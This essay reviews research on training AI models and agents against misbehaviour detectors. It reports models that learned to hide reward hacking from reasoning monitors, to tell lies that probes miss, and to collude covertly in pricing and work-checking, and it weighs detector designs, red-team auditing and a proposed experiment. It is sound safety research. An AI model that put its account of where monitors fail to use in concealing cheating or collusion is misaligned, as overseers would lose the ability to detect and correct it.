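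To find out when this happened, Baker and colleagues let each model retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the baseline model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised model's accepted attempts, while the baseline model's rate stayed low.

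A developer who stopped training at the right moment could keep the early benefit, but that moment is hard to recognise without an independent check for cheating.

The penalty may still have reduced harm, since the penalised model cheated less overall. But OpenAI could no longer find the cheating that remained. During the training of the advanced model, alarms had helped researchers trace two widespread cheats to bugs in the tasks. The cheating rate fell sharply after they fixed the bugs.

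In this experiment, a single model cheated on coding tasks. This is not collusion, because the model had no partner that needed to understand it. The monitor was also easier to fool than it had to be, because it could not read the model's actions. Baker and colleagues think complex cheating may be harder without a written plan, though they expect more capable models to get better at cheating without one.

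### Whether the effect appears elsewhere

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced the effect in open models, which outside researchers can train and inspect. The effect appeared both on programming problems with an honest solution and on a task where only cheating earned a reward. After the text monitor stopped working, probes that read the models' internal activity still caught a high share of the cheating. But the training penalised only what the text monitor flagged, so the probes might work less well if developers made them part of the reward.

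Concealment learned on some tasks can also carry over to others. In experiments on two small Qwen models, researchers rewarded cheating on three kinds of question but penalised reasoning that revealed it. They then tested the models on a fourth kind and on medical questions. In the clearest runs, the models kept cheating on the new questions and the monitor flagged almost none of it. The same happened when the penalty applied only to the summary after the reasoning, so a developer may weaken a detector without training on the text it reads. The evidence for transfer is mixed, however, because concealment carried over in only two of four cases when the researchers removed the question formatting used in training.

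Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a narrow penalty harmed monitoring much less than a broad one. They trained models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and measured how well a monitor could predict each model's behaviour. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, the monitor's performance fell sharply. When they penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating, performance fell in only one of 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect the effect was small because those topics rarely came up in training, and they describe the experiments as limited. A penalty that applied more often might have done more damage.

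### When training against a detector produces honesty

In the worked example, honest work wins if the detector catches enough hidden misconduct. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied how good a detector has to be in practice. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used 5 percent of the examples to train a probe to recognise lies from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

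They then simulated reviewers who preferred lies unless the probe exposed them. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe missed scored 2, and a lie it caught scored −1. False alarms did not lower a truthful answer's score, because any flag led to a more careful review.

With one training method, the model wrote its own answers and learned from their scores. When the probe caught 57 percent of lies, the trained model lied in 93 percent of its answers, compared with 8 percent when the probe caught 95 percent. The change was abrupt, with models lying more than 85 percent of the time when the detection rate was below about 70 to 75 percent.

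Honesty would have paid at a much lower detection rate if the probe had caught lies at random. A lie that it catches with probability d earns, on average:

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

The expected reward for lying falls below the 1 point for telling the truth once the detection rate, d, exceeds one third. The models kept lying even when the detection rate was about twice that, because they learned to tell the kinds of lies the probe missed, and nearly all of their lies went undetected. A detection rate measured on ordinary lies can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will work after a model has trained against it.

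How much the model explored during training also mattered. A second method trained the model on the fixed pairs of answers instead of answers it generated itself, so it had little chance to learn which lies the probe missed. Models trained this way lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates.

Another influence was how closely training held the model to its starting point. The first method subtracts points as the model's answers drift away from those of the original:

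total score = reward − β × drift

With a detection rate of about 70 percent, a large β reduced lying to nearly zero, while a β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90 percent of the time. With a detection rate of about 90 percent, β made much less difference. This protection depends on the original model, which was already fairly honest. Holding a model close to its starting point would not help if it colluded to begin with.

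The results suggest that making a detector tougher can have opposite effects, depending on its detection rate. At rates below about 70 percent, the models lied in most of their answers, but those trained against the better probes told fewer lies that a separate, fixed detector could catch. The models mostly stopped lying only at rates above about 75 percent. The agent in the first section's model likewise concealed its collusion after one improvement in detection and stopped colluding after the next.

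An operator can sometimes cross this range without building a new detector. Cundy and Gleave raised the probe's detection rate from about 68 to 91 percent by changing its threshold. This also raised its false-positive rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, leaving the careful reviewers ten times as many false alarms to clear. An operator without such reviewers would penalise honest conduct.

The range would probably differ for collusion, because it depends on the data and on how much reward undetected misconduct brings. Still, 70 percent detection is well above the 25 percent that Mohsin and Rahman's better language-model judge achieved in the committee experiments. Their strongest probe caught 86 percent, but nobody had trained the colluders against it.

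It is also unclear what would happen with more capable models. Lie detectors that read internal activity tend to be more accurate on larger models. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of undetected lies, so a developer would need a higher detection rate.

### How much pressure each use applies

Developers can use a detector without making it part of the reward. The table ranks five uses from the least pressure on the model to the most.

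| Use of the detector | What its verdict affects | Pressure on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | What that person investigates | None, unless the person then changes the training |
| Block an action | Whether the action takes effect | None on the weights, though an agent with a memory may adapt |
| Discard a run and try again | Which attempt the operator uses | None on the weights, but the attempts that remain are those the detector accepts |
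| Choose among model versions | Which weights the operator keeps | Usually weak, but it accumulates if the choice is repeated |
| Penalise in the reward | How the weights change after each attempt | Strong |

A detector can have some influence on training even if it only alerts developers to problems. Baker and colleagues fixed bugs that their monitor had helped them find, but cheats that the monitor missed could still earn rewards. They describe the resulting pressure toward cheats the monitor misses as very slight, and they have not found evidence that it changed the model.

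The retry experiment is the best evidence that discarding runs is safer than penalising them. The rate of cheating among accepted attempts stayed low for the baseline model, which had never trained against the monitor. But halfway through training, the model often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries, so the operator would have paid for many discarded attempts. Discarding runs also becomes a form of training against the detector if the developer later trains the model on the attempts that passed.

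A detector has much less influence when developers use it to choose among versions than when they use it to penalise agents during training. Picking one of eight versions draws at most three yes-or-no answers' worth of information from the detector, whereas a training run that penalises flagged attempts might use its verdict 100,000 times. The weaker pressure can still build up if developers choose this way in every new generation, as in the earlier arithmetic of copying survivors.

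A penalty can also enter training by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models it used to score attempts had been able to read the written reasoning, though it found no sign that its models had become harder to monitor. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

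Redwood Research largely agreed, but pointed out that OpenAI's tests could have missed changes in rare statements. It estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the training had taught the models not to mention power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even a tiny fraction of a leading model's training may exceed the total in almost any published experiment on this question, so researchers can't say how much accidental pressure is safe.

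### Whether to keep some detectors out of training

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against applying strong training pressure directly to the written reasoning of advanced models. It acknowledges that light pressure can help, but advises extreme caution because developers may not be able to tell when a model begins to hide its intentions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on what they learn by examining how it produced them. He quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worries especially about training against a monitor that never changes.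 Mowshowitz expects much the same problem even if developers keep updating the monitor.

The essay *When should we train against a scheming monitor* uses probabilities to analyse the choice. Suppose 60 percent of a developer's training runs produce an honest model, 30 percent produce a schemer that gets caught, and 10 percent produce a schemer that goes undetected. If the developer starts again whenever it catches a schemer, six out of seven models that eventually pass will be honest.

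If the developer instead retrains each schemer until it passes, some will become honest and others will learn to hide. Retraining is better than starting again only if more than six out of seven become honest. The essay's coefficient R compares the ratio of honest models to hidden schemers with and without training against the monitor. Training improves the ratio only if R is above 1, meaning the model learns more than how to avoid the monitor. Nobody has a reliable estimate of R for advanced models, and starting again may be extremely expensive.

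Leaving a detector out of training also has a drawback, because misconduct that people see but don't correct can still earn rewards. Baker and colleagues' baseline model was easy to monitor, but it cheated more as training went on. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, though it acknowledges that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. The case is strongest for frequent misconduct that does little damage each time, since developers learn little from seeing the same failure repeatedly.

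Some researchers want to train on models' internal activity as well. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed a method that uses probes as a source of reward. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda argues that such methods could be very helpful for safety. He doesn't know whether using them on advanced models would do more good than harm, and thinks researchers should find out. One critic replied in a comment on Nanda's post that developers need these tools as an independent test of whether training has worked. The critic objected to selling the technique to leading AI companies, but not to all research on it.

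These positions are compatible if a developer has several different kinds of detectors. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that giving up one of them to training may be a reasonable trade, and that the real danger is training on all of them. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted. But the Qwen experiments suggest that a detector can lose its value even when developers never train on it directly, so developers cannot assume that a detector they kept out of training still works.

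Keeping detectors out of training also doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning will reveal deception. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it is probably better not to train against that reasoning, but he warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out even without such training.

### Training several agents against collusion

Direct evidence on collusion is very limited. No published experiment appears to have trained several language-model agents against a collusion detector and then measured how much collusion it missed. Rose and colleagues evaluated probes as detectors, and Nakamura and colleagues audited collusion in teams of agents, but neither group tested the effect of training agents against these tools. The penalties on retaliation and high prices described in the previous section were applied to much simpler pricing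 agents.

Two agents may be less likely to learn to hide collusion through trial and error than a single model is to learn to hide cheating. If a concealed method works only when both agents use it, and each tries it independently in 1 percent of attempts, they will both use it in one attempt in 10,000. This obstacle is smaller if one agent can understand the other's hint without having learned it first, as accomplices often did in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments. Training many copies of one model together could also spread a successful method to both partners at once.

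The closest experiment is in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which describes its method as the first to train language-model agents against collusion when they check each other's work. In its task, as in Cahyono's, an agent is supposed to have a log before it accepts its partner's work, but the log is usually too long to send. The partner's work is correct 87 percent of the time, and the agents are rewarded for judging it correctly, so they learn to accept it without the log. The researchers count an episode as collusive when both agents do this.

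A fixed penalty for accepting faulty work would not reliably solve this problem. Suppose a correct judgment earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the partner is right with probability p, rejecting without the log pays better only when:

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty has to be larger as the agents become better at their work. It has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95.

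Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the agents for following the evidence rule. Without the log, an agent earned 0 for rejecting the work and lost 1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, the agent earned 1 for a correct judgment and lost 1 for an incorrect one. A simple program checked whether the log had arrived by comparing it with the messages, so the training did not depend on a detector's estimate of whether the agents were colluding.

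The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 interactions of six episodes each. In ten-episode tests on new tasks, the rate of collusion fell from 65 to 1 percent, while the agents' success at their own work barely changed. The agents still accepted about 92 percent of the time when the log arrived, so they had not just learned to reject everything. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its decisions.

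This is good evidence that training can reduce collusion when a rule is precise and a program can check it. An agent could not avoid the penalty by writing messages that sounded more innocent, because the penalty applied to the decision to accept. But the researchers counted only acceptance without the log as collusion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have found another way to collude if one had been available and profitable.

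The method also needs a check that the agents cannot tamper with. Luo and colleagues note that agents in the July 2026 incident faked records of their own tool use, and suggest digitally signed records or logs that agents can add to but not change. They acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence requires judgment, such as a ban on price cartels, since high prices alone do not prove collusion.

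## How red teams can tell less collusion from better-hidden collusion

In *PROVE*, Luo and colleagues could count collusion directly because a program recorded whether each log had arrived. Most operators can count only their detector's alarms, which fall whether agents collude less or hide it better. A red team, a group that deliberately looks for a system's failures, can help an operator tell which has happened.

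Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of collusion and raises no false alarms. If it raises 40 alarms per 1,000 interactions, 50 of those interactions are collusive. Later, it raises only 10 alarms per 1,000. Collusion has fallen to 12.5 per 1,000 if the detector still catches 80 percent, but is still at 50 if it now catches only 20 percent.

False alarms also distort the count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that, applied to collusion, is:

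share of interactions that are collusive = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, the original 40 alarms per 1,000 interactions imply 44 collusive interactions. The later 10 alarms imply 6 collusive interactions if the detection rate is still 80 percent, and 26 if it has dropped to 20 percent.

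A detector that rarely raises an alarm may be weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in the work of agents handling transactions. By the paper's rough estimate, if such a judge reported defects in 10 percent of cases, the true figure would be 29 to 56 percent.

### Planting known cases

A red team can estimate the current detection rate by planting cases of collusion and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, the detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent, and 10 alarms per 1,000 interactions imply about 12 to 14 collusive ones. If it flags 20, the rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent, and the same 10 alarms imply 35 to 75. In this example, 100 planted cases are enough to tell less collusion from better-hidden collusion.

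The red team has to repeat the exercise whenever the agents change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the same error rates, one judge's results made Gemma look 33 points less accurate than Qwen. An operator who measured a detector's error rates once and then retrained the agents could similarly conclude that collusion had fallen when it had risen.

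Planted cases also have to resemble the agents' current collusion. If the agents have switched to a new method and the red team plants the old one, the detector may still flag 80 out of 100 planted cases. The operator would then wrongly conclude that collusion had fallen to 12.5 per 1,000.

Agents may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use more type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) in situations that looked like tests. They then suppressed every mention of testing that they could detect in one model's reasoning, but its use of type hints still differed by 7 percentage points between test-like and other situations. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. A red team therefore cannot assume that agents believed a planted case was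 real just because they never mentioned a test.

### Measuring harm and keeping a detector in reserve

An operator can also measure the harm itself. Suppose each collusive interaction overcharges a customer by $20. The original 50 collusive interactions per 1,000 would cost customers $1,000, and if three-quarters of the collusion stopped, the cost would fall to $250. For agents that share work, the equivalent harm is the value the rest of the team loses, which the *Colosseum* audit measured.

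When collusion is rare, ordinary price variation can hide the change. If prices typically vary by $10, the operator needs about 2,800 interactions before the change and 2,800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall.

The cost would also fall to $250 if all 50 collusive interactions continued in a hidden form that overcharged by only $5 each. Customers would be just as well off as if most of the collusion had stopped. But the operator would still want to know about the hidden schemes, because they could become more profitable as agents got better at them.

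Prices can change for unrelated reasons too, such as rising costs. To allow for this, the operator can pair up similar groups of agents and randomly choose one group in each pair to face penalties from the detector. In the other group, the detector should run silently so that the operator can compare alarms as well as prices. The groups should not trade with each other or share memory, because collusion could then move between them.

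Red teams can look for hidden collusion with a second detector, as long as nobody has trained or selected the agents against that detector. In an example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, only 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developer intended. In the example, 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 of each kind would pass, so a developer who keeps the first model that passes has a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. Training every model to pass would probably leave the chance at about 10 percent.

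Holding the test back helps much less when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, holding the test back raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

A reserved detector can also help show how much collusion the main one misses. Suppose the reserved detector leads investigators to 30 confirmed cases, and the main detector had flagged only 6 of them. This suggests that the main detector catches about 20 percent of collusion. The estimate will be too high if both detectors catch the same easy cases, so the reserved one should use different evidence, such as bids instead of messages. The reserved detector may also become less accurate when developers train agents against the main one, as the Qwen experiments suggest, so the red team should test it with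 planted cases.

### What recent detectors cover

In April 2026, Rose and colleagues introduced a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes trained on one kind of collusion can recognise others. They trained the probes on 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, in which two members of a four-agent committee secretly steered a vote. They then tested them on 72 runs of six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing, and on 40 runs of the card game with covert signals.

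At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best method caught all the collusion in the card game but only 38 percent in the other tasks. Those tasks included 36 honest runs, too few to measure such a low false-positive rate precisely. The best way of combining the agents' scores also varied between models and tasks. An operator has to choose a method in advance, and so should expect to do worse than these results.

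The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested them on a work-checking task like Cahyono's, and in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent accepted work it could not verify. The five methods had ranking scores between 0.49 and 0.73. A ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a random collusive case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reading the agents' explanations would not have helped much, because only 2 of the 229 cases contained reasoning about collusion. Some of the 229 cases may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

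Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, published in November 2026, help explain the gap. Their strongest probe perfectly separated colluders from agents that had refused the same instruction. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's ranking score fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59 percent of cases in which agents had been told to collude but never did.

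To find a signal of the decision itself, they gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join, and trained a probe to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused. This probe kept a ranking score of 0.73 without the instruction, but it caught only 45 percent of collusion attempts in the earlier example of thresholds.

Mohsin and Rahman also reduced alarms without reducing the number of groups told to collude. With the probe and its threshold fixed, the detection rate fell from 87 percent to 71 percent when they warned agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity, and to 55 percent when they also told colluders to evade it. An operator counting alarms would have seen 18 and 37 percent fewer. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

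*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, October 2026) proposed a test based on how agents respond to reworded messages. The tester takes a message that an agent received from its suspected partner, rewords it without changing its meaning, and has the agent's model respond to both versions several times. The tester then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that lacks the agent's private instructions and notes. If the rewording changes the agent's behaviour but not the outsider's, the original wording probably carried a private signal.

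Suppose the suspected colluder lowers its price in 80 percent of its responses to the original message and 20 percent of its responses to the reworded one, and otherwise keeps its price the same. Its behaviour has shifted by 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price 30 percent of the time in both cases, its shift is 0, and the gap between their shifts is 0.6.

Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, running ten markets in each of five conditions. When two sellers shared a private code, the gap was 0.59 (95 percent interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was about 0.5 when the speaker also stated an intention in plain words. In the three conditions without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01. These included markets where two sellers shared a bonus, which the test is not designed to detect.

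An AI monitor that read only the speaker's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets that were supposed to be free of collusion. Some of those flags may have been justified, because sellers in those markets openly discussed price floors, which could count as collusion.

The partner–outsider test needs a record of what each agent read, but no access to the model's internal activity. It misses codes that depend on what a message means rather than how it is worded. Denamganaï also scripted the speaker's messages and assumed the colluders did not know about the test.

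| Detector | Form of collusion it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads messages | Overt | Plans that agents never put into readable words |
| Probe of internal activity | Overt or hidden, mainly when agents have instructions to collude | Much uninstructed collusion, and agents whose internal activity the operator cannot see |
| Partner–outsider test | Hidden, when the code depends on wording | Codes that depend on meaning, and overt or tacit collusion |
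| Forced price cut in a copied market | Tacit, when sellers punish undercutting | High prices without punishment, and collusion outside pricing |

### Why the red team has to adapt

A fixed set of test cases can overstate how well a detector works once colluders start to adapt. Suppose the set is split equally among four concealment methods, and the detector catches 95 percent of cases for three of them but only 35 percent for the fourth. Its overall score is 80 percent. If the agents learn that the fourth method works best and all switch to it, the detection rate falls to 35 percent.

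*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor for hidden coordination in auctions. The monitor's ranking score was 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. The collusion in the tests included a code that never changed, so these scores may not hold against agents that revise their methods.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes a contest in which the red team keeps changing how it hides messages, based on what the detector has learned to catch. Each test uses a hiding method that was absent from the detector's training. The detector's threshold is set using control runs without collusion, which keeps the false-positive rate near a chosen level. The contest produces a curve showing how detection changes from round to round.

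The proposal also measures how much information the colluders exchange, because better-hidden messages usually carry less information. A low detection rate is less worrying if the undetected signals carry too little information to coordinate a price. The paper argues that a monitor that sees only outward behaviour cannot do better than chance when colluders communicate below a certain rate.

An adaptive red team shows what agents could do if they tried to evade a detector, which may be more than they would do unprompted. It can also miss part of the threat, because the proposed red team adapts without changing the model's weights, and agents trained against the detector might hide collusion better.

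Retraining the detector after each round can make it seem to improve more than it has. Suppose the red team finds 50 cases that the detector misses, and its designers retrain it until it catches 45 of them. It might still catch only 15 of 50 new cases that use other methods. If the designers report only the result on the original cases, they will give a detection rate of 90 percent, when 30 percent is a better guide to how well the detector catches methods it wasn't retrained on.

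The damage is greater if the operator also uses those cases to choose which agents to keep. Agents that collude in other ways survive and may multiply, while both the detector and the agents seem to improve on the same 50 cases. To avoid this, the red team should reserve whole methods of concealment for the final evaluation and replace them once anyone has used the results to make changes.

The threshold needs checking too. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of innocent cases flagged 2.5 percent in one direction and 4 percent in the other. An operator can correct the threshold using only honest interactions from the new task.

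### Whether AI agents could have safe tests

A safe test must let innocent agents pass whatever their partners do. For agents that set prices, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes an audit that comes close. It measures a seller's regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. If a seller charged $10 on 100 days and earned $300, but would have earned $400 by charging $8 on those days, its regret is $1 a day.

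A seller that keeps its price high for a cartel usually has high regret, because it would have earned more by undercutting the prices the others were charging. The audit aims to let sellers use any good pricing algorithm, provided it collects enough data to show that its regret is low. Showing this is hard because nobody observes what the seller would have sold at other prices.

The original audit required algorithms to have some chance of charging every possible price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data. They also show that a looser standard, under which an algorithm only has to do as well as the best single price it could have charged throughout, would fail. A rival can manipulate an algorithm that meets this standard into charging more than the competitive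 price.

An auditor can ask whether a firm's bid made sense for that firm alone, since competing firms are supposed to pursue their own profits. Teams of agents have no equally clear standard, because teammates are supposed to share information, divide up work and rely on one another, and colluders do the same things.

An auditor could instead check whether each agent chose what was best for the whole team. But an honest agent might fail this test because it made a mistake, misread its instructions or knew something the auditor did not. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the same wrong answer can be deception by one agent and an error by another, so the record of what an agent did may not be enough to tell deception from error.

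Safe tests are more feasible where an honest agent can always follow a precise rule. In *PROVE*, an agent could comply by rejecting any work that arrived without a log, whatever its partner did. To test a reviewer, an operator could submit the same work under different agents' names and check that the verdict stays the same. An honest reviewer might still fail this test if it had good reason to trust one agent more, unless the rules told it to judge only the work.

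The partner–outsider test may be unsafe for a similar reason. Teammates can develop an innocent shorthand that an outsider would not understand, a case Denamganaï leaves for future work. An operator could ban shorthand to make the test safer, but this might make the team less efficient.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether stronger detection pushes agents toward concealment by randomly varying a detector's strength and breadth while keeping the task the same. Groups of five AI suppliers would bid in a long series of identical auctions. The researchers would set the suppliers' costs, so they would know the competitive price. The agents would have instructions to maximise long-run profit, and they could message each other and keep notes between auctions. All groups would read the same ban on collusion.

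The weak detector would check a random 30 percent of auctions and the strong one 90 percent. Each would have a narrow version that reads only messages and a broad version that also applies a safe test to the bids. Fines would be the same size in all four conditions, and a fifth set of groups would face no penalties. If the average overcharge varied by about $5 from group to group, 100 groups in each condition would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a $2 difference.

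The researchers would measure the overcharge in every group and run the message detector silently on every auction, so that alarm counts were comparable. They would use the partner–outsider test to check for hidden collusion and forced price cuts in copied auctions to check for tacit collusion, and neither test would ever lead to a fine. At the end, they would plant new cases in copies of each group to re-estimate the detection rates.

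The most direct comparison is between the strong and weak narrow detectors. The table shows what the researchers would expect with the strong one.

| Agents' response to the strong narrow detector | Message alarms | Overcharge | Collusion found by the reserved tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop colluding | Lower | Lower | Same or lower |
| They hide it and earn less | Lower | Somewhat lower | Higher |
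| They hide it and earn as much | Lower | Same | Higher |

If the reserved tests found more collusion under the strong narrow detector but not under the strong broad one, the detector's breadth would explain the difference. A higher overcharge under the strong narrow detector would mean tougher detection had done more harm than good.

In the first stage, the researchers would not remove or copy groups or retrain agents, so any increase in hidden collusion would have to come from agents changing their behaviour. In the second, the researchers could copy the most profitable groups that escaped a fine, and in the third, they could train agents against the detector. Comparing the stages would show how much hidden collusion comes from the agents' own responses and how much from operators copying groups or training agents.
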